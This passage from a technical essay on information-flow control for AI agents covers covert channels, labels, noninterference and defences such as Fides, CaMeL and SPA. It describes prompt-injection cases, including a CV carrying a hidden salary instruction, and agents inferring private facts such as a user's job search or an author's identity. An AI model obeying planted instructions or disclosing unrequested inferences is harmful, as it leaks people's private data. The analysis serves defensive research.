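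Agents may also make such inferences without an attacker or a plan. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete clauses. Each reveals little alone, but the assistant combines them, concludes that the user may be looking for another job and puts this in the report.

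Their benchmark has 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind. In each one, two to five tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports, and the task doesn't require that conclusion. Six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98.0% of tasks on average and stated or clearly implied the conclusion in 88.6%. The rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two results to 93.4% when it needed five.

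Four of the models were also tested with their reasoning mode on, and they disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of answers. The best of three privacy instructions reduced this to 69.8%. In 11.0% of cases, the model reached the conclusion in its visible reasoning but left it out of its answer.

Qiao and colleagues deliberately put a revealing detail in every tool result the task needed, so they say these rates don't show how often this happens in real use. The benchmark does show that agents readily combine such details when they have them. Ogundoyin and Ikram's zero is therefore little reassurance to an administrator whose agents handle payroll reports, because the figures in those reports come directly from the salaries.

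### What models infer from ordinary text

Agents can also infer personal information from text that nobody thought of as data about a person. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from ordinary online posts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and the price of karak, a kind of tea, and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place names suggest Doha. If the post is recent, it also suggests the writer's age, because a pupil aged 12 to 17 in 2010 would be 28 to 33 in 2026.

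Newer agents can go on to identify the author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had an agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to answer in the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

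The researchers point out that people who link to their real identity are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. In a test on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted, the agent apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches.

How far anyone should trust such a match also depends on whether the author is likely to be among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of named matches that are correct:

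`precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)`

Here π is the share of authors who are among the candidates. For those authors, T is how often the agent names the right person, and M is how often it names a wrong one. F is how often it names somebody for an author who isn't among the candidates. Suppose T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. If every author is among the candidates, 91% of the agent's matches are correct. If only 1% of authors are, 32% of its matches are correct.

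An agent can compensate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one author in 10,000 has a match, their agent could still identify about 9% of those who do, at 90% precision. This estimate seems shaky because it requires the agent to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million authors without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such authors.

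For a company, the most obvious risk is probably an anonymous staff survey. If Baker can read both the comments and everyday messages, it may be able to tell who wrote what, although nobody gave it the names. An agent's own notes can allow similar inferences. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measures privacy loss from an agent's memory as the share of a simulated user's 24 attributes that a model can correctly infer from the whole record. By that measure, a memory store could reveal a great deal even if no note in it states a restricted fact.

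### Refusing, adding noise and withholding

A system can try to prevent inference by query auditing. It records the answers it has given and refuses a new question if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal restricted data. For totals and averages, a program can treat each answer as an equation and check whether the equations determine anyone's salary. The system would refuse to release the November average if it had already released October's.

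A refusal can reveal restricted data. Suppose Baker learns that three people earn 180,000 in total and then asks for the highest of their salaries. If it is above 60,000, Baker can't tell whose it is, so the auditor can answer. The answer would reveal individual salaries only if all three people earn exactly 60,000, so a refusal tells Baker what each of them earns. The auditor can avoid this by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the true answer, using only the questions and its earlier answers, but then it has to refuse many harmless questions too.

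As with the limit on yes-or-no answers, setting a separate limit for each agent isn't enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) derives an upper bound on what a chain of agents can reveal when each stays within its own limit, and that bound roughly doubles with every agent added. Answers in ordinary prose have no equations to check, so the auditor has to rely on a model's judgement, as Patil and colleagues' defenders did.

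Differential privacy works by adding random noise to answers. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two versions of the data D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

`Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]`

With a small ε, every output is almost as likely whatever one person's record contains, so it reveals little about that person. (A stricter condition, noninterference, would let no output depend on Tom's salary at all, which would rule out publishing the team's average.)

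Suppose salaries range from 0 to 100,000. Changing one person's salary can change the total by up to 100,000, so with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise that averages 100,000 in size. For a team of five, the reported average salary would typically be wrong by 20,000. Baker couldn't work out Tom's pay, but the report would also be too inaccurate to be useful to anyone else. For 5,000 employees the typical error would be 20, so differential privacy suits company-wide statistics much better than reports on small teams.

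The protection weakens with every answer because the values of ε add up. After ten answers at ε = 1, the total is 10 and e^ε is about 22,000, which guarantees very little. The system therefore needs a fixed limit on the total ε across all questions and has to stop answering when it reaches that limit.

Differential privacy is also a poor fit for much of what agents read. Lermen and colleagues note that its designers intended it for structured databases and statistical queries, whereas their own agent works from ordinary prose. The guarantee also covers only one person's record at a time, so noise that hides each person's contribution won't hide a secret plan to close an office if the plan shows up in hundreds of people's calendars.

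The remaining option is to withhold some facts that Baker would otherwise be allowed to read. An analyst who lists every combination of facts that reveals a secret can protect it by withholding at least one fact from each combination. Mathematicians call a smallest set of such facts a minimal hitting set, and *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a paper on what public records reveal, suggests using one to repair a leak once it has been explained. For example, Baker could work out Dana's salary from her grade and the pay scale, or from the team's averages before and after she joined. Withholding her grade and one of the averages blocks both routes. But Baker may need the grade for its work, and the repair covers only the routes the analyst thought of.

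### What the recipient already knows

Suppose an old note in Baker's memory says that Dana earns 2,000 less than the national average for her job. When Baker reads the national average in a newspaper, it can calculate her salary. This works even though no one at the company released any data, and even if the national figures don't include Dana.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, used a similar example in 2006 to explain why no useful release of data can guarantee that nobody will learn a secret from it. Someone may already know the one fact that, combined with the release, reveals the secret. Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that including Dana's record makes little difference to what anyone can learn. This holds whatever Baker already knows, but it doesn't stop Baker from working out Dana's salary.

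Auditing and withholding depend on a list of what Baker knows. No one can write a complete list for an AI agent, because its model learned an unknown number of facts in training and the agent may also be able to search the web, read its own notes and ask other agents. The payroll system has no record of what the agent learns in any of these ways.

The list would also have to include what Baker will learn later. When the October report came out, the average of 60,000 didn't reveal anyone's salary, so an auditor would have had no reason to withhold it. The average became revealing only when Tom left and the next report came out, and by then Baker had already read it.

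## What do information-flow rules forbid that access rights allow?

Nobody can list everything Baker knows, so it may be easier to restrict what Charlie does with the salaries after reading them. Access rights don't do this, as the mailbox case showed. Information-flow control adds rules about where data, and anything derived from them, may go after someone reads them.

### The confinement problem

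Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, such as a tax calculator. The customer wants the program to use the data without passing them to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a bad calculation, which leaves wrong results.

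The program could leak the data in many ways:

- It could remember them and hand them over the next time its owner calls it.
- It could write them to a file that its owner can read, or send its owner a message.
- It could encode them in the bill, because the owner gets a copy.
- It could open and close a file that the owner's program also tries to open. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, each attempt tells the owner's program one bit. Two more files can signal when a bit is ready and when the other side has received it.
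- It could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program could detect the pattern from how fast the computer responds.

Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel. A storage channel uses anything that the confined program can write and an outside program can read, including the file that is either open or closed. A legitimate channel is an output that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the computer. The shared prompt cache described earlier, where a fast reply can reveal someone else's prompt, also fits this definition.

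Complete isolation would solve the problem, but then the program couldn't ask the operating system to read a file. Lampson therefore proposed that a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or it is confined too. Under this rule, an AI agent like Charlie can't escape its restrictions by giving the salaries to a helper, because the helper gets the same restrictions. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, which would rule out most agents with a memory store.

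To prevent leaks through the bill, the customer can work it out beforehand from published prices, and the program's owner can refuse the job. The operating system can hide changes in the computer's load by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This may be very inefficient, so Lampson suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might just limit how many bits can get out.

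Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. He thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but closing covert channels would slow systems unreasonably. To block timing signals, a system would have to give each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity, and the program's user could still measure real time with a watch.

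### No reading up and no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules against storage channels for the US military, beginning with *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Each subject has a clearance, which shows how far the organisation trusts it, and each file or other resource has a classification, which shows how sensitive its contents are. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give the two main rules in plain terms:

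- Simple security property: a subject may read only resources classified at or below its clearance. People often call this "no read up".
- *-property (pronounced "star property"): a subject may write only to resources classified at or above its clearance. This is "no write down".

Consider again the reader, the store and the writer from the protection graph:

`A --r--> S <--w-- B --r--> F`

Suppose file F holds the salaries and has a high classification, agent B has a high clearance, and agent A has a low one. If store S has a low classification, "no read up" allows B to read F and A to read S, but "no write down" forbids B from writing to S. If S instead has a high classification, B may write to it, but "no read up" forbids A from reading it.

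The rules work for a path of any length. Whenever data move along a read or write arrow, they go to a place at the same level or a higher one, so a complete path from F to A would require:

`level(F) ≤ level(B) ≤ level(S) ≤ level(A)`

This is impossible if F is above A. The rules would also stop the forgotten synchronisation service, provided it had a clearance. It would need a high clearance to read B's new store, and then it couldn't write to A's.

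The *-property applies to B even if B is honest and careful. It doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, so it is useful for an agent that someone might trick with a planted instruction. On an ordinary access list, an administrator can give B the right to read F and write to S, but under Bell and LaPadula's rules, no administrator can give B both rights while the levels stay as they are.

The rules protect only secrecy. By themselves, they would let Baker write to File 3 without reading it, so Baker could overwrite everyone's salary. An organisation would still want an ordinary access list to prevent this.

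### Labels for combined data

A single ranking of secrecy levels, from unclassified to top secret, is too crude for most companies. The payroll and legal teams may each have secrets from the other, with neither ranked above the other. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised the levels to labels, which need not form a single ranking.

Denning's model has a set of labels, a relation that shows which flows the policy permits, and an operation for combining labels. The notation A → B means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B. The relation has three properties:

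1. A → A. Data may stay where they are.
2. If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on moving data from A to C by moving them through B.
3. If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same label, because two labels that permit all the same flows are redundant.

The join, written ⊕, combines two labels. If a program calculates a result from data labeled A and data labeled B, the result gets the label A ⊕ B. This is the least restrictive label that respects the restrictions on both inputs. Both A and B may flow to A ⊕ B, and A ⊕ B may flow to every other label that both of them may flow to. A finite set of labels with these properties and a least restrictive label forms a lattice.

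Labels can simply be sets of permitted readers. As in Liu's rule for conversations, everyone who can read the destination must already be a permitted reader:

`A → B if and only if B ⊆ A`

The join is the intersection of the two sets. Suppose that Ann and Bob may read a budget, and Bob and Cy may read a list of planned redundancies. If an agent writes a memo using both, only Bob may read the memo:

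`{Ann, Bob} ⊕ {Bob, Cy} = {Ann, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Cy} = {Bob}`

Ann mustn't see the memo because it may reveal something about the redundancies, and Cy mustn't see it because it may reveal something about the budget. If the agent adds a document that only Cy and Dan may read, the new label is empty, so nobody may read the result. This can easily happen when an agent uses many sources for one task.

Denning's own example uses labels that name the kinds of data something contains, such as medical, financial or criminal records. Combining medical and financial data produces a label with both, so the join here is a union. Restrictions accumulate in both versions. Denning also suggests labelling names and salaries separately in a database, so that a policy can let Baker read the list of staff and the list of salaries, but not a table that shows who earns what.

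The second property, transitivity, makes the rules much easier to enforce. If each operation is permitted on its own, any sequence of them is permitted too, so the software can check operations one at a time instead of searching the whole protection graph for paths.

### Information from a line that never runs

The software also has to notice when information moves, which can be difficult inside a program. Suppose that a is secret and is either 0 or 1, and consider these two lines:

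`b := 1`

`if a = 0 then b := 0`

When the program ends, b equals a, although no line copies a into b, as `b := a` would. If a is 1, the program skips the assignment on the second line, and b still reveals the value of a.

Denning calls a direct transfer such as `b := a` an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when a value determines whether the program carries out an operation. Agents can produce implicit flows too. If Baker knows that Charlie will send a message whenever Dana's pay goes above 60,000, Baker can infer from the absence of a message that it hasn't.

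In the 1970s, J. S. Fenton designed an abstract computer that could catch implicit flows. It labels the program's current position as well as its data. When the program reaches an "if", the machine joins the condition's label to the position's label and checks every write inside the "if" against the result. In the two-line program, it would block the assignment `b := 0` if the policy doesn't let `a` flow to `b`.

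This works if every variable has a fixed label. It can fail if labels change with the data, as Fenton showed with a three-line program. Here a is secret and true or false, and b and c start with the lowest label:

`b := false; c := false`

`if not a then c := true`

`if not c then b := true`

| Value of a | After the second line | After the third line | Label of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | c is still false and has the lowest label | b becomes true | Lowest |
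| False | c becomes true and gets a's label | b is still false | Lowest |

In both cases, b ends up equal to a but has a label that lets anyone read it. The machine raises a label only when the program writes something, so it misses the leak, which comes from a write that doesn't happen. Denning's solution was for the compiler, which translates the code, to find all such possible writes before the program runs. It then adds an instruction that raises c's label after the second line, whether or not c has changed.

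Blocking a forbidden operation can also leak information. Denning describes a program that leaks a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations. Its owner can then learn the number by counting the errors in the log. Checking the whole program before it runs avoids this.

Bell and LaPadula's rules prevent implicit flows without examining what the program does internally. A program that may read a secret can't write to any place at a lower security level, regardless of what triggers the write. This also blocks many harmless writes.

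### What noninterference guarantees

Labels and levels are ways of enforcing a policy. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) sought to state precisely what such a policy should achieve. They say that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

The definition compares two histories. Let w be any sequence of commands that users might give, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of the first group's commands removed. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every sequence w and every user u in the second group:

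`out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)`

Suppose Charlie saves the salaries in the folder, and Baker then lists the folder's contents. If we remove Charlie's command and run the sequence again, Baker sees a different list, so Charlie interferes with Baker. Charlie would also interfere with Baker by saving an encrypted file that Baker couldn't read, because Baker would still see the file in the list.

If the condition holds, the second group can't learn anything about the first group's actions from the system's outputs. This is true whether the flow would have been explicit or implicit, and however many other users might have helped. Goguen and Meseguer express Bell and LaPadula's aim as a rule that users at any level must not interfere with users at a lower one.

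Noninterference covers only what the formal model of the system counts as output. If the model includes the text on Baker's screen but not how long it took to appear, a system can satisfy noninterference and still leak through timing. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out inference from data users are allowed to see. If the policy lets payroll publish team averages, noninterference doesn't limit what Baker can work out from them.

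Few useful systems satisfy noninterference completely, because people usually connect users or agents so that they can affect each other. If Charlie asks Baker to book Dana's review, the request changes Baker's calendar. A login page fails the condition too, since its reply to a guess depends on a password that somebody else chose. So does a shared disk that returns a "no space left" error to Baker after Charlie has filled it. Noninterference forbids any effect, regardless of size, so all of these count as failures, just as a leak of the complete payroll would.

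### Who may relax a restriction?

Systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised relaxation of the restrictions on data or on a result derived from them. For example, under the join rule, a team's average pay has all the restrictions of the salaries used to calculate it, so before it can be published, someone has to decide that more people may read it.

This decision doesn't fit easily into a lattice. Suppose salaries may go to a reviewer, and the reviewer may send approved figures to all staff. If the permitted-flow relation includes both flows, transitivity means that salaries may also go straight to all staff without review. Goguen and Meseguer's definition doesn't assume transitivity, so a policy can permit the two steps without permitting the direct flow. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (1992), a report from the research institute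 SRI International, later extended their definition to handle such policies.

Goguen and Meseguer also allow policies in which two groups may affect each other only through one set of commands. For example, Charlie may affect Baker only by submitting a form to a release program, and everything else Charlie does must leave Baker's view unchanged. The policy shows exactly where information may cross, but it doesn't limit what the form contains, so somebody has to check that separately.

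Permission to read data shouldn't include permission to declassify them. Bob may read the memo, which is based on the budget and the redundancy list. If he could also add Ann to its readers, the restriction on the redundancy list would depend entirely on him. Adding Ann should require approval from whoever set that restriction, and adding Cy should require approval from whoever restricted the budget. A memo based on ten sources might need ten approvals, which is a strong reason to keep unnecessary sources out of an agent's context.

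Some designers handle exceptions by exempting certain programs, called trusted processes, from the flow rules. Goguen and Meseguer consider this unnecessarily dangerous and recommend a precise rule for what each such program may do. In one of their example policies, a command to change anyone's permissions has no effect unless a designated security officer gives it.

This objection seems even stronger for agents. If Charlie can declassify whatever it considers harmless, the rule again depends on Charlie's judgement, and anyone who can trick Charlie can get the salaries. A small program that publishes only team averages is safer, but whoever approves it has to check the formula and also guard against inferences like the one about Tom's salary.

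### Boebert's argument against capabilities

The flow rules so far could work with access lists or with capabilities, the tokens that give their holders rights. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that an "unmodified" capability machine could not enforce "no write down". The argument, as Miller and colleagues present it, has four premises:

1. Capabilities are the only thing that controls programs' access to storage.
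2. A capability consists of a reference to a storage object and a mode of access, such as read or write.
3. The system hands out capabilities according to Bell and LaPadula's rules.
4. A subject can put a capability anywhere it can write data, and get one from anywhere it can read data.

Let Baker and the shared folder be at the low level, and Charlie and File 3 at the high level. By the third premise, Baker can read and write the folder, while Charlie can read the folder but not write to it. The attack then takes three steps:

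1. Baker copies its capability for writing to the folder into the folder itself.
2. Charlie reads the folder and gets the capability.
3. Charlie reads the salaries in File 3 and writes them to the folder.

Every capability the system issued was correct. Baker's capability then moved from the low level to the high one, which the flow rules permit for data. But once Charlie had it, salaries could move from the high level to the low one.

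Miller and colleagues agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they reject the fourth premise. They write that in nearly all capability systems, reading or writing a capability is a different operation from reading or writing data, and the system can permit one without the other. In their version of the example, Charlie may read data from the folder, but no one may read or write capabilities across levels, so Charlie can't get Baker's capability out of the folder and "no write down" holds. They add that researchers have formally verified this result for any capability system that controls the two kinds of transfer independently.

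Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that Miller and colleagues' *Capability Myths Demolished* answers criticisms of capabilities by extending the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015). Miller and colleagues would answer that their design meets Boebert's definition of "unmodified", because capabilities are still the only control on access. The complaint has some force if one thinks of a capability as having only a read or a write mode. But the dispute is mostly about names, since Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's argument holds for any system that can't distinguish capabilities from data.

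Access tokens in text have this problem. Miller and colleagues give the example of Amoeba, an operating system whose capabilities were strings of bits that anyone could copy. They call such designs password capability systems and say that engineers have protected some of them against the problem. The ordinary access tokens described earlier have no such protection.

Earlier, the danger was that Baker might find Charlie's payroll token. In Boebert's attack, Charlie gets Baker's token instead. Baker pastes its own token for a public folder into a support ticket, perhaps to help with a fault, and Charlie reads the ticket. A filter that checks messages to Baker for payroll data would not catch this, because Baker sent the message and it contains nothing secret. But Charlie can now use the token to publish salaries in the folder, and the folder's access check will allow it.

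The designs that keep tokens out of agents' contexts would prevent this, since Baker would have no token to paste. Alternatively, the software that carries out Charlie's requests could check Charlie's own clearance before every write, whatever token Charlie presents. The token alone would then not be enough to write to the folder, so Boebert's first premise would no longer hold.

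## Can information-flow rules be enforced on a language model?

Denning's join rule gives a result the restrictions of everything that went into it. A compiler can find out what went into an ordinary program's result by reading the code. A language model has no such code. It computes each output token from the whole context, so any part of the context may affect any part of the output, and nobody can tell by looking which parts did.

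The safe rule is therefore to give every output the restrictions of the entire context, as with derivative classification. Once Charlie has read the salaries, it can't send Baker even a harmless scheduling request. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) warn that these restrictions soon cover nearly all of an agent's later context and block useful information.

Some recent systems keep the safe rule but keep restricted data out of the main model's context. Others relax the rule.

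### Fides: labels in the surrounding software

Microsoft's Fides (2025) uses the software around the language model to label data. Each label lists who may read the data and marks it as trusted or untrusted, because an attacker may have written some of what an agent reads. When the software combines data, only readers allowed to see every source may read the result, and the result counts as trusted only if every source does.

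The basic version works like this:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software attaches a label. Different fields can have different labels, so an email's date might be trusted and its body untrusted.
2. The software keeps a label for the context, which combines the labels of everything in it.
3. When the model requests a tool, the request gets the context's label.
4. Before running the tool, the software checks the request against a policy. One policy allows important actions, such as bank transfers, only if the request is trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

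On its own, this version has the problem of growing labels, so Fides adds three features:

- **Variables.** If a result has a stricter label than the context, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The context's label stays the same. The model can give the name to another tool, and the software then fills in the contents and checks their label.
- **An isolated model.** A second model, which has no tools, can read a variable and answer a question about it. The main model chooses the form of the answer, such as yes or no, and the software enforces that form and stores the answer in a new variable.
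- **Inspection.** The main model can open a variable. The contents then enter the context, which takes on their label.

### A confidential file and an outside recipient

Only the payroll team may read File 3. Suppose the payroll manager asks Charlie to check the file to see whether anyone new starts in November and, if so, to ask an outside training company for a date.

| Step | What enters Charlie's context | Who may read what Charlie writes next |
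|---|---|---|
| The manager makes the request | The request | Anyone |
| Charlie opens File 3 | The name `file_3` | Anyone |
| The isolated model checks for November starters | The name `answer_1` | Anyone |
| Charlie opens the answer | "Yes" | The payroll team |

If Charlie tries to email `file_3` to the training company, the software blocks the message because the company isn't among the file's readers. It does this whether Charlie misjudged the task or followed a planted instruction.

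After the last step, a strict policy would also block the harmless question "Do you have a date in November?", because Charlie wrote it after learning something from File 3. Fides offers a way around this because its labels can also record how much information an answer can hold. An administrator can then write a policy that allows a yes-or-no answer, which declassifies one bit.

However, the label doesn't show how many bits have been revealed in total. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so twenty yes-or-no answers could still reveal a six-digit code unless something else limits the questions.

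Fides also guarantees less than noninterference. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the direct movement of restricted contents but not what an agent's decisions reveal. Someone who can see which tools Charlie uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about File 3. The guarantee doesn't cover timing either. Microsoft's researchers considered noninterference too restrictive because, after reading File 3, Charlie could use almost no tool that writes where outsiders can read.

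### What the checks cost

The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With checks, neither the ordinary agent nor Fides fell for any. (AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers examined them by hand and found actions that the policy had blocked or that it was right to allow.)

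The checks alone stopped the attacks, so the advantage of Fides is that it can complete more tasks with those checks in place. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

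The drop between the first two rows is the effect of growing labels on an ordinary agent. Fides recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies rarely hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones would presumably handle variables better still.

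A better model won't fix every failure, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Hiding data also encourages guessing. A version of the agent that couldn't open variables named the right hotel when asked for a highly rated one, without having seen any ratings. Calls to the isolated model also take extra time and tokens.

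These results are good evidence about prompt injection but weak evidence about confidentiality. The tested version stored data as variables only if they were untrusted, regardless of confidentiality, and it didn't restrict the form of the isolated model's answers. Its email policy also allowed messages to people who weren't permitted to read the data, as long as no untrusted data had influenced the request. The researchers reasoned that the user must then have intended the disclosure. The policy for creating or sharing files checked only trust.

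Under those policies, Charlie could put the salaries in the shared folder for Baker, since no attacker wrote any part of the request. To prevent this, a company has to enforce the rule about readers even when everything is trusted. In the test, only the tool for adding people to calendar events had such a policy.

### CaMeL and planning before reading

In Fides, the main model can decide what to do next after learning something from a tool. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) doesn't allow this. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a program and never sees the values the program handles. A second, quarantined model interprets what the tools return but can't change the program. For the training company, the program might read File 3, have the quarantined model look for people starting in November, and send an email if there are any.

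Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. (CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but they restrict data, whereas the capabilities described earlier give their holder rights.) A policy could require, for example, that a payment go only to an account number from the company's own list of suppliers. A simple trusted or untrusted mark can't express that rule. But as Girrens and Wang point out, the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

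Multi-CaMeL extends this separation to several agents, which have to send each value's records along with it. If Charlie sends Baker a sentence without its list of readers, Baker's software can't check who may read it. The model that plans Baker's work also shouldn't read Charlie's messages, because they may repeat text that an attacker wrote.

### Dropping labels that don't seem to matter

Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that influence a response. Their method looks for a smaller part of the context that produces a response about as good as the original. The model then writes the response again from that part alone, and the new response gets only that part's labels. If Charlie can suggest a meeting time from the calendar alone, the salary list's label is not passed on, so Baker may read the suggestion.

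The model wrote the new response without the salary list, so the response can't quote it. But the decision to leave the list out may depend on what the list contains. For example, Charlie might book a longer meeting for anyone whose pay has changed. If Dana's pay is the same, the calendar is enough, and Baker gets the response. If her pay has changed, the response needs the list and keeps its restrictions, so Baker gets nothing. Baker can then infer whether Dana's pay changed from whether a response arrives, so the method no longer guarantees that what Baker sees is independent of data outside Baker's label.

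GIF tries to measure influence. A language model first converts each token into an embedding. Štorek and colleagues estimate how much the model's probabilities for the next token would shift if someone made small random changes to the embeddings of one passage. If they would hardly shift, the passage has little influence at that point. The score approximates the mutual information between the random changes and the output:

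`score = Σ ½ log₂(1 + τaᵢ²)`

Here τ is the variance of the random changes, and aᵢ is how strongly the output responds to changes in direction i. The sum runs over the independent directions in which the embeddings can change. A direction with no effect on the output adds nothing, and one with τaᵢ² = 3 adds one bit. The total depends on the chosen τ, so an administrator can use it to compare passages but not to measure how many bits of a salary have leaked.

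In one example, a hiring agent must reject applicants with too little experience. An applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributed 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open models on three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks. GIF found nearly all the violations. That alone is weak evidence, because a method that flags everything would also find them all, and GIF is supposed to avoid flagging too much. Its performance as a first stage is more informative. When a small model reviewed the flows GIF had flagged, the combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations,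 but scores from small open models carried over to models up to 200 times larger.

Štorek and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that, under some assumptions about smoothness, GIF's score doesn't understate the influence of sufficiently small changes around one particular prompt. Someone who wants to know Dana's salary cares about larger changes, such as replacing 58,000 with 70,000. If an administrator drops the salary list's label because of a low score, the proof doesn't show that Charlie's message is independent of the list.

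### Labels that last until the next session

All of these systems have to preserve labels when they save information to memory. If Charlie summarises the salary list on Monday and saves the summary without its label, an agent that retrieves it on Thursday will treat it as unrestricted.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores the label with the data. It also plans before it reads, like CaMeL, and checks the whole plan before any tool runs:

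1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of stored results, such as "list of salaries, from Monday's request". It doesn't see the results themselves.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, use a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat.
3. A checker follows the labels through the plan. If a tool would receive data that it may not have, or untrusted data where it needs trusted data, SPA rejects the plan.
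4. Otherwise, the software carries out the plan exactly as written and saves the results with their labels.

The checker also handles implicit flows, much as Fenton's machine does, by giving every step in a branch the condition's label. If the email tool may not receive payroll data, SPA would therefore reject the plan that emails the training company only when File 3 lists a November starter. The rejection reveals nothing about File 3, because the checker checks only labels, not contents. But none of the six steps can approve an exception, so SPA has no equivalent of Fides's exception for yes-or-no answers.

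SPA also never gives the planning model its reasons for rejecting a plan. With that feedback, the model could keep revising an unsafe plan until SPA accepted it.

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so Girrens and Wang built a version called AgentDojo-MQ. They split each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests, at points where a later part needed an earlier result. GPT-5.4 worded the requests, which they reviewed by hand. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, did the planning.

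| Test | Flow rules | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading had already stopped almost every attack. On AgentDojo, the flow rules prevented the last 4 successes in 949 attempts and cost nearly half of the completed tasks. (On AgentDojo-MQ, two of the attacks that counted as successful with the rules on came from plans that SPA had in fact rejected.)

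The attack was a weak test of the flow rules, so these results may understate their value. The attack planted instructions in data that SPA's planning model never reads. The rules are meant for cases like Girrens and Wang's example, in which an agent saves an invoice with an attacker's account number on it and the user asks the agent to pay it the next day. The plan is what the user wanted, so only the label on the account number shows that something is wrong.

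Most of the lost tasks also failed because of trust labels. A typical rejected plan passed something from a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted data. The tests therefore don't show how much work a company would lose if it enforced only the restrictions on who can read data.

Hiding the contents of stored results from the planning model lowered task completion much less. Without the flow rules, task completion on AgentDojo-MQ was 62.5% when the model saw only descriptions of the results and 65.9% when it saw their contents. The plans it made from descriptions alone retrieved an earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where one was needed and existed.

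### Reconstructing a flow afterwards

SPA works only for agents that run inside it. For other agents, an investigator may have only a log and want to know, for example, how Dana's salary got into a report. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which is meant to answer such questions from records of what an agent read, wrote, saved and retrieved.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of these events. When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the names of its sources alongside it and recovers them when an agent retrieves it, even days later. When the agent then does something sensitive, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint compares the email with every source that could have reached it:

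1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text earlier.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares embeddings to find content that the agent has reworded.
4. It repeats this comparison with short pieces of the source, since one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.

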